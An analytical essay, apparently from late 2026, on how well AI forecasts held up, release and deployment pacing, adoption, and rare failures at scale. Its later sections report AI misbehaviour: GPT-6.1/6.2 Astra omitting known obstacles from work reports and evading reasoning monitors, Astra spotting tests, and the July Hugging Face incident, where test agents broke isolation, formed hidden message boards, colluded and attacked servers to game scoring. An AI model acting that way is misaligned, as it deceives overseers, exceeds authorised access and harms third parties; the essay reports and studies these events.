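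Amodei's forecast about code also shows how much grading depends on the scope of a claim. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, as saying in January 2026 that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei's forecast may have been nearly right for Anthropic but wrong for everyone else. In January 2026, Amodei also predicted that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. Todd's rule would extend the six-month deadline to July 2027. The forecast will probably need some of that extra time, since OpenAI's agents succeeded at fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

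### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it makes numerical predictions for specific dates. It is named for the year its authors thought most likely for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the actual pace of progress on each measure with the pace in the scenario. For example, the scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

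They estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Across individual predictions rather than categories, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. By July, newer data had raised their main estimate to about 75%. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90%.

Actual progress on time horizons was only 0.66 times as fast as the published graph forecast, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as the forecast model should have shown.

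Even 75% of that pace is very fast. The scenario ran for about 2.7 years, from April 2025 to the end of 2027, and at 75% of the speed the same events would take until about the end of 2028. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that if METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research by an amount that the scenario did not reach until five months later. They all now expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to replace a company's entire human research staff, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

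AI progress can be behind the scenario on benchmarks and ahead of it on acceleration, because these are different quantities. But the evidence for the reversal is a single assessment with wide error margins. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's redacted report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also says the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

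### The miss on mathematics

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics, if at least one of the recent proofs is correct. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. People had solved only one by December 2024, when AI Impacts asked researchers how long AI would need to solve problems like these. The median researcher expected it to take until about 2054.

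On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Hours before the announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpoge, of Anthropic, had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their approach, but OpenAI denied having any access to their work.

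OpenAI's solution is a serious claim but has not been established as a theorem. In late October, Todd noted that nobody had formally validated it and said that doing so could take several years. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. In 2002, Grigori Perelman released his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the institute's prize problems that people had solved, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010.

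The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alpoge and Claude, from November, has stronger evidence because a computer can check it. The original was 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no assumptions, but this is much less work than checking every step. Independent mathematicians should do it, since Anthropic's own employee and model produced the proof.

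If either proof holds, AI passed the milestone less than two years after researchers put it about 29 years away. However, a median of 29 years doesn't mean that they thought an early solution was impossible. If the chance were the same every year, a forecaster with that median would expect a solution within two years with probability

$$1 - 2^{-2/29} \approx 5\%.$$

Even a good forecaster will sometimes see an event happen that they gave a 5% chance. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027, a forecast he now calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

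New forecasts have lagged behind events. In September, after OpenAI's announcement, the Russian mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky guessed that AI would help solve most of the five remaining Millennium Prize Problems within five to ten years, according to RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»*. He said he might well be wrong and joked about everyone solving them by New Year. The report of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about two months later.

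The breakthrough's implications for other work are less clear. Around the start of 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* named superhuman FrontierMath scores as one sign of a fast path to AGI. But in its slow scenario, models also achieve increasingly impressive results in mathematics, while their gains are limited to problems with clear answers and have little wider impact by 2035. The essay's other signs of a fast path include continual learning and success on work without clear answers, and the evidence for these is much weaker.

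In a joint letter on 11 September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the discipline's real goal. The forecasters' milestone may therefore have measured less than it seemed to when people assumed only a great mathematician could reach it.

### Why a missed forecast does not prove a jump

Forecasts can be far off even when progress is smooth. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. A forecaster who expected time horizons to double every 6.5 months, roughly the long-run rate, would predict a 13-fold increase over two years. If time horizons doubled every four months instead, the increase would be 64-fold, about five times the forecast.

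Todd made a milder version of this mistake, often choosing numbers halfway between the slower and faster trends. He also misjudged low benchmark scores. He points out that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the number of problems solved. A forecaster who expects another two-point gain after the rise to 4% will predict 6%, but the score will reach 8% and then 16% if it keeps doubling.

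A score can't keep doubling once it passes 50%, so the odds are more useful there. These are the number of problems solved for each one unsolved:

| FrontierMath | Best score | Solved per unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | about 2% | 0.02 |
| End of 2025 | 40% | 0.67 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 16 |

The odds doubled about every 2.6 months over the first 13 months and about every two months over the next nine, a moderate acceleration. Todd's forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 implied a doubling roughly every eight months. He was wrong by more than three years mainly because he expected this much slower rate. There could have been small jumps between the three scores, but the acceleration can be explained without them.

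A real jump in AI progress should also surprise people who expected fast progress. But *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, and Todd says that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. This suggests that forecasters misjudged how quickly benchmark scores were rising.

The mathematical breakthroughs surprised even most people who expected fast progress, so a jump is more plausible there. But AI Impacts' formula would need a long record of how hard an open problem AI can solve, and no such record exists. Solving a famous problem is also all or nothing, so models could have improved steadily at research mathematics for two years before the first success made headlines.

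Evidence from ordinary work also supports smooth progress. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. The tasks all suit language models, so the finding may not extend to work that models can't yet attempt.

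An accurate forecast doesn't rule out a jump either, since the jump from aircraft to missiles in 1957 was predictable.

### Jobs and economic output

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by now. Todd did too, though he expected rapid technical progress. The prediction was fairly safe, because the trend in national output rarely changes within two years.

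Many forecasters correctly expected AI to have small economic effects, but partly for the wrong reason, because they also expected weaker AI than they got. Since the effects were small even with more capable AI, they probably overestimated how much a given level of capability would change the economy in the short run. AI companies' revenue beat most forecasts, but even $100 billion a year is small compared with the output of the whole economy.

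Forecasters still expect AI to have modest economic effects in most cases. *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues questioned economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Respondents expected moderate AI progress by 2030 to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. They expected rapid progress to boost growth substantially, but only AI industry insiders thought growth would exceed 4% a year. At 4%, output takes about 18 years to double, far longer than the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

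*Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports a bigger change under the fastest scenarios, with growth at levels not seen since the Second World War and fewer people in the labour force. These forecasts cannot yet be tested because they are conditional on progress that the economy has not had time to absorb.

### The chance of explosive progress

AI Impacts has also asked researchers what would happen after high-level machine intelligence. Most expected technological progress to accelerate greatly at some point, but few expected this to happen immediately. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that progress would become explosive within two years, and a 10% chance that AI would by then be vastly better than people at every task. In 2022, the median respondent gave an 80% chance of a dramatic speed-up within 30 years, such as a tenfold increase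 in the pace of technology.

The surveys also asked directly about the feedback loop, using the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2022, 54% of respondents thought this argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly right. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that its questions were almost identical to those of 2022, so the two years' answers can be compared.

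Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of frontier developers. The developers' staff know more about current systems, but they also have more reason to believe their work will transform the world.

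A small online poll of 103 researchers by Cybernews in early October 2026 found no consensus even about what AI could already do. According to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% thought AI could already improve itself recursively, 21% expected this within two years and 35% within three to 25 years. About half thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

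The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance of AI making as much progress in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. In scenarios where AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters' estimate rose to 18%.

Making six years of progress in two would require three times the old pace, or about 24 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The recent pace has been about 14 points a year, so the whole field would have to speed up by another 70% and sustain that for two years. METR estimated a slightly larger speedup for Anthropic alone.

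## How release decisions and adoption set the pace of deployment

Most of these forecasts concern what developers will be able to build. The public sees a new model only when its developer releases it, and the model affects the economy only when people find uses for it. Release decisions can make steady progress look like a series of jumps to the public, but slow adoption can still make the economic effects gradual.

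### How delay creates a step

While a company holds a model back, its researchers keep working on the next one. If models gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is close to the recent pace, a three-month delay leaves the public about 4 points behind the company's best model, and a one-year delay leaves it 15 points behind.

The public sees this gap as a jump only if the company closes it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months, each 3.75 points better than the last. The last column of the table shows the largest jump the public sees, measured with AI Impacts' formula in years of progress at the earlier rate.

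| Release policy | What the public sees | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Release every model at once | 3.75 points every three months | 0 |
| Release every model a year late | The same steps, a year later | 0 |
| Skip one model, then release the next on time | One step of 7.5 points after six months | 0 |
| Release every model a year late, then release the newest at once | One step of 18.75 points | 1 |

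In the last case, the public gets the usual 3.75 points plus the 15 the company had withheld. At a constant rate of progress, closing the gap can't produce a jump longer than the original delay, so a company would need ten years of secrecy to cause a ten-year jump. It would need less time if its research had also sped up without anyone outside noticing.

Slow progress does help here, because less improvement builds up during a delay. After a year's delay, the backlog is only 3 points if progress is 3 points a year, compared with 30 points if it is 30 a year.

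Competition also limits the size of the steps, since a company typically leads the ECI for only about seven weeks. If one company withholds its new models for a year, its customers may see a large step when it releases one, but they can buy a rival's model in the meantime. The best model available to the public will then jump only if that company is far ahead of everyone else.

### Why developers wait and why they hurry

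A developer needs time to find out what a model can do and to protect it from theft and misuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

These safeguards take computing power as well as time. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. At that rate, a fixed set of chips can do only about 83% (1/1.2) as much useful work as it could without monitoring. OpenAI also said that securing its research systems had caused great cost and delays.

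Some models are too expensive to serve to the public, such as the large model that SemiAnalysis said Anthropic kept in-house in 2024. A company may also want to keep a new method secret, or use its best model for its own research first. Governments can delay releases further. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* relays a report that Astra would be the first model to go through a planned American review, which would require official approval before release.

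Outsiders often can't tell which reason matters most. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists some cynical explanations for the leading companies' caution that summer: they wanted to shut out competitors, wanted to cut spending before going public, or had run out of computing power. Chips were scarce at OpenAI, but a shortage doesn't explain why the company stopped Astra work that already had chips.

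The main pressure against delay is commercial. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation concerned with risks from AI, points out that every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. Each company may therefore want a slowdown without wanting to go first. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

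A pause would set a developer back further if AI took over AI research. Today, a month's pause gives rivals about a month's lead. 80,000 Hours argues that a rival whose AI could do all of its research might make several months' worth of progress in that time, and get faster as it went.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026 because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. It released the related Claude Fable 5 to the public about two months later. At 15 points a year, general capability rises only 2.5 points in two months, although Mythos was much further ahead in cybersecurity. The restriction gave Anthropic's partners time to fix bugs before more people could use similar models to find them. Mythos still prompted regulatory scrutiny, and in September the Pentagon affirmed that it was banning the model,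 according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

OpenAI's decisions that year are easier to follow because the company announced many of them as it went along:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late July | Demonstrated Astra to politicians and regulators in Washington |
| 7 August | Said Astra might be at the Critical level, and paused internal work on it that did not meet new security rules |
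| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Classified Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | Began to release GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | Scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused training of its most capable models after a security incident |
| 1 October | Resumed training |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

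In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI had given no release date, so nobody outside the company knows how long it delayed Astra. The first warning came 27 days before the release. The ECI rises about one point in that time, much less than the uncertainty in a typical model's score. OpenAI released the model it had held back rather than a newer one, so the delay probably postponed the increase in publicly available capabilities without making it larger.

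OpenAI released Astra in stages. Businesses got it first, so that they could fix vulnerabilities, and its general capabilities reached the public within days. OpenAI planned to release its advanced cyber abilities more slowly. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that only a small group of testers would get these at first, followed by defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. Most users would get a version that refuses such requests.

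This works only if the refusals are reliable. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate detection systems and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. Even so, public users may sometimes get help that is meant to be restricted.

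More testing time doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. 80,000 Hours reports that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. In one of OpenAI's own tests, which tempted models to attack nearby security systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them 56% of the time and Astra never did. That result is less reassuring if Astra recognised the test.

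### What followed the withheld model

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

This is the third policy in the first table, where a company skips a model. The two public versions came out 75 days apart, and at the recent pace the ECI rises about 3 points in that time. If GPT-6.1 had come out halfway through, users might have seen two steps of about 1.5 points instead. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.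 Those points are on a different scale from the ECI, but the improvement was not dramatic, and the lower cost may have mattered more to customers.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 more quickly than GPT-6. According to Rojas, it became available to most paying users in ChatGPT Work, the Codex programming tool and the developer interface on the same day.

The extra time didn't solve every problem. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the systems that monitor a model's written reasoning.

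### Whether pauses store up a larger step

When a company pauses releases but continues its research, unreleased progress accumulates. If it instead stopped all research and training for three months, it would resume with the same models, and the public would see steps of the usual size three months late.

Real training pauses fall somewhere in between. Researchers still have ideas, suppliers still deliver chips, and the company can train smaller models. If half of normal progress continues this way, a three-month pause would build up about 2 points of delayed progress, which the company could gain soon after it resumed training. A pause of several years could build up far more, as in the overhang argument.

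OpenAI's pauses were too short to test this. The first stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. The second followed a security incident in September and ended on 1 October, so it lasted less than a month. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its defences during the pause and cut off internet access for training. Even if the two pauses had stopped all progress, they would have set OpenAI back by less than two ECI points. The actual setback was probably smaller, since OpenAI quickly used most of the chips freed by the August restrictions to work on other models. The hold on the largest run lasted longer, and its effect is harder to estimate.

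The public frontier did not visibly slow down. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had both passed GPT-6 Astra's September score, Fable 5.2 by an unusually wide margin. No evidence links that large step to OpenAI's pauses, but the step shows that one company can do little to smooth public progress by slowing down alone. If every leading company paused releases together but kept training, the public would see larger steps when releases resumed. If they all stopped training as well, the steps would be smaller but the total delay longer.

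### OpenAI's case for small steps

OpenAI has long argued that releasing successive models is safer than holding them back until AGI. Sam Altman repeated part of this argument two days before Astra's release, in a post quoted in *Astra* (Reece, 2026). He wrote that people everywhere need to see where the technology is heading and what models do in practice.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, written by people outside OpenAI, gives the fullest case for gradual deployment. It tries to state OpenAI's position as strongly as possible, without endorsing it. It argues that frequent releases let developers find problems while the next model is only slightly more capable. Developers can also use each model to help check its successor, which works better if the two are similar. Governments often make rules only after they have seen a problem, and people need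 time to learn what a new system can do. If a careful company withholds its model, a rival will probably release something similar later, so the public will see a bigger step anyway.

Altman also thinks it is safer to reach AGI early, because there are fewer leading companies to coordinate now than there may be later, and less idle computing power for a breakthrough to exploit. The essay adds that a month is more valuable once very powerful systems exist than before, since safety researchers can experiment on them. On this view, it is worth giving up some time now to have more time when those systems exist.

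Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much time a pause now would take away later, and how valuable that later time is. One reader of the essay guessed that better hardware and better methods contribute about equally to progress. Hardware would keep improving during a pause in AI development, so a six-month pause now would mean about three fewer months later. The pause would still be worthwhile unless a later month was more than twice as valuable as one now. Another reader thought time during takeoff was ten times more valuable for safety research, in which case the three lost months would outweigh the six gained. Both numbers are guesses. If takeoff has already started, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it might have, a pause now would provide this more valuable time.

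The case for small releases is stronger than the case for reaching AGI early, and the two are separate, since a company could develop AI slowly and still release every improvement. Another reader objected that the technology mostly determines how fast takeoff goes, so OpenAI can't simply choose a slow one. But OpenAI can choose how often to release a model, as long as each one is safe enough. With GPT-6.1, it decided that a larger step later was better than a small step with a model it didn't trust.

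### Why adoption may be slow

In *AGI is not a milestone*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI would not shock the economy because putting a model to work after its release takes decades. Companies have to build useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, while governments have to settle what the law allows. A more capable model does little to speed up most of these changes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that when AI makes some tasks cheap, people move to tasks it can't yet do, so jobs change before they disappear. They also note that even the Industrial Revolution brought average growth of less than 3% a year.

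*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains the delay with the example of electric power. Factories used to drive their machines with belts connected to a central power source. Replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy straight away. Electricity also let factories arrange their machines more flexibly, but they had to adopt new designs to benefit. The economists think generative AI is similar in this respect. They also compare it to the microscope, because it can make research more productive. They expect it to raise productivity, but at a speed that nobody can yet predict.

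Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that a company's announcement of AGI would have no practical consequences. OpenAI came close to making such an announcement in September. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company said GPT-6 Astra likely marked the onset of AGI, and that its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words of the title. No economic shock has followed in the three months since. That is a short test, but the label seems to have mattered little.

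Astra's cyber abilities led OpenAI to restrict access, pause some of its work and change how it monitors its models. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AGI declarations. But it is a problem for their broader claim that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, because attackers can exploit a software flaw without waiting for companies to retrain their staff.

### What the adoption figures show

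The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026. At the recent pace, the ECI gains about 10 points in that time and time horizons, the length of tasks models can do, grow about fourfold. The share of firms using AI grew by only about a fifth.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, which becomes a straight line when plotted in log-odds. The log-odds of adoption rose from −1.52 to −1.27, a gain of 0.25 in eight months. If that rate continued, half of firms would use AI in about three and a half years and 90% in about nine. That would be fast compared with the spread of electricity but far too slow to count as a single event. Two survey results are a weak basis for a nine-year projection, and the survey data don't distinguish firms that use AI occasionally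 from those that have rebuilt their business around it.

In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was still 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this if reorganising work is the hard part of adopting AI.

Consumers have adopted AI much more quickly. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven, four years after its launch. They needed only a device and an internet connection. Some narrower uses can spread even faster. Zvi reports that purchases made through AI agents grew 80-fold in three months in late 2026, doubling about every two weeks. He attributes this to agents becoming good enough to be useful to ordinary shoppers. The total is still tiny, and that rate can't last, but the growth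 suggests that steady improvement can produce a sudden surge in use where the shops, payment systems and customers are already in place.

Slow adoption also leaves more for people to adopt later. If most firms have barely begun to use the models of 2026, a product that makes those models easy to use could raise output quickly without any advance in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that a single product is unlikely to remove every bottleneck at once, and the McKinsey results support that view so far.

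### Is a single deployment event plausible?

OpenAI can now reach an enormous number of people overnight by putting a new model into ChatGPT, because users don't have to install anything. In that sense, single deployment events already happen several times a year. They rarely feel momentous, because each new model replaces one that was nearly as good. The public would get something very different from what it had the day before only if a release followed a long period of secrecy or a real jump in research. Even then, most of the economic effects would take years.

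The change can be larger for customers selected for early access. A company that gets a model like Mythos Preview early may gain an ability that it lacked a week before and that its competitors still lack. The surge in disclosed vulnerabilities in June 2026 suggests that a few dozen organisations with the right model can affect widely used software. Sudden effects like this are most plausible in fields such as cybersecurity, where a small group of skilled users can act on a model's results immediately.

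Sudden deployment is easiest inside the developer, which doesn't have to find customers, write contracts or persuade sceptical managers, and already owns the chips. 80,000 Hours cites OpenAI's figure that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, so adoption there is far ahead of the rest of the economy. METR's evidence on Anthropic's unreleased models shows that a company's pace can change before outsiders can measure it.

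A company's staff can start using a model before the company knows how capable it is, as happened with Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded on the evening of 6 August, after a few days of tests, that it couldn't rule out Critical capability. By then, staff were already using Astra for internal work, and Altman had shown it to politicians. After reaching that conclusion, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, instead of just in reinforcement learning and evaluations.

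OpenAI has since started putting internal deployments through some of the stages it uses for public releases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that models like Astra must now pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. The company has also shown that it can reverse an internal deployment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, the September pause covered internal use of its frontier models as well as their training.

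An internal deployment still wouldn't transform the economy in a day. The new model would usually replace a slightly weaker one, and it would have to share the same chips. Its main effect would be on research, where even a large speed-up takes weeks or months to produce better models. But the public would have little warning, and a company ahead in automating its research could extend its lead before rivals or governments responded.

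Narayanan and Kapoor think AI research has many bottlenecks besides labour, but they concede that recursive self-improvement might cause some sudden effects, and they recommend early-warning systems for it. OpenAI's safety ratings are one such system. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI published this warning in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of release, after its staff had already started using the model internally.

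## How surprise events happen without a capability jump

Two of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026 happened during OpenAI's training and testing, and were caused mainly by models it never meant to release. In July, its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A few weeks earlier, an agent had broken into an Australian government health portal, but the public didn't hear about it until September.

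Events like these can surprise people even if capability has not jumped. A rare behaviour may finally occur because people run a model often enough. A model may gain access to tools, shared systems or other copies of itself. Or the event may have happened months ago and only now been reported.

### Rare behaviour at scale

If a model has a chance *p* of behaving badly each time it runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* runs is

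$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs on average, this gives:

| Runs | Chance of at least one occurrence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 3 million | 95% |

If a failure is rare enough, a tester who runs the model 1,000 times will almost certainly miss it. Even passing all 1,000 tests is weak evidence of safety. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of passing them all, and it would fail about 3,000 times in a million runs.

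Growth in use can therefore produce a surprise without any change in the model. Suppose people run the model 10,000 times a month and usage doubles every four months. The chance of seeing the one-in-a-million behaviour in a given month rises from 1% to 47% in two years. Usage grows smoothly throughout, but the public doesn't see the behaviour until the first incident.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

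Developers can learn more from a small test if they measure how close each attempt came to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the chance that a model would misbehave if someone sent it the same request many times. A request that the model refuses in a single test might still succeed once in 10,000 attempts.

Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest chances of success. Let *Q*(*n*) be the chance that only one request in *n* exceeds, which is roughly what a tester should expect from the worst of *n* requests. The researchers found that it tends to follow

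$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

They estimated *c* and *k* from the ten most dangerous requests in a small test, then extended the curve to larger numbers.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. The left-hand side falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by 0.75. The worst of 100,000 requests should then succeed about 2% of the time, and the worst of a million about 5%. The developer could forecast this without having seen any request that worked reliably.

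To test the method, the researchers generated requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

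The researchers also gave a model many sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Here the forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

These results are encouraging, but a factor of ten is a large error for a company deciding whether to release a model. The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test, but going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. The method also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but attackers change their approach when one fails, and customers find new uses for a model. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what an agent does during hours of unsupervised work.

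A developer also has to decide which behaviour to look for before estimating how common it is. The calculation requires runs to be independent, which they aren't if one copy of a model can influence the others.

### New access and the Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. OpenAI had removed some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they shared a service for installing software, and some used it to get online and exchange messages.

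METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and copied some private data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

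Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems. A day later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

The agents were trying to get a good test result, and most of those involved had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers but wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got them. They attacked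 Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring.

It is hard to say whether capability had jumped before the attack. The model behind most of it was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never released the model, so the public ECI can't show whether it was ahead of the trend. It was clearly very capable, since its agents found several unreported security flaws. A jump in cyber skill is possible, since there is evidence that Mythos Preview was well above the earlier cyber trend. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part and reproduced one of the main attacks.

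The test conditions had a large effect. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test fell by as much as a hundredfold or more. This preliminary result suggests that the same model could be safe enough in one setting and dangerous in another. Agents that took part more often had also received more computation for their tasks than OpenAI's public products allow.

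Contact between agents made their behaviour much more dangerous. If each of 10,000 agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of setting up a hidden message board, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. If the agents are properly isolated, that agent cannot communicate with the others. If a tenth of the others can find the board and join, a thousand agents are soon working together. Testing agents individually would give the same one-in-10,000 figure in both cases.

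The behaviour was probably more common than this. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) mentions another message board that agents set up five hours before the main one, and two more on the same service. OpenAI also found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more frequent during one of the training runs that produced the model, because training rewarded them.

OpenAI had foreseen part of the danger, so it tried to isolate the agents. The extent of their cooperation was harder to foresee. Even after OpenAI's first announcement, Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or belonged to the same team. Instead, she found hundreds of agents on different tasks working together, some of which risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

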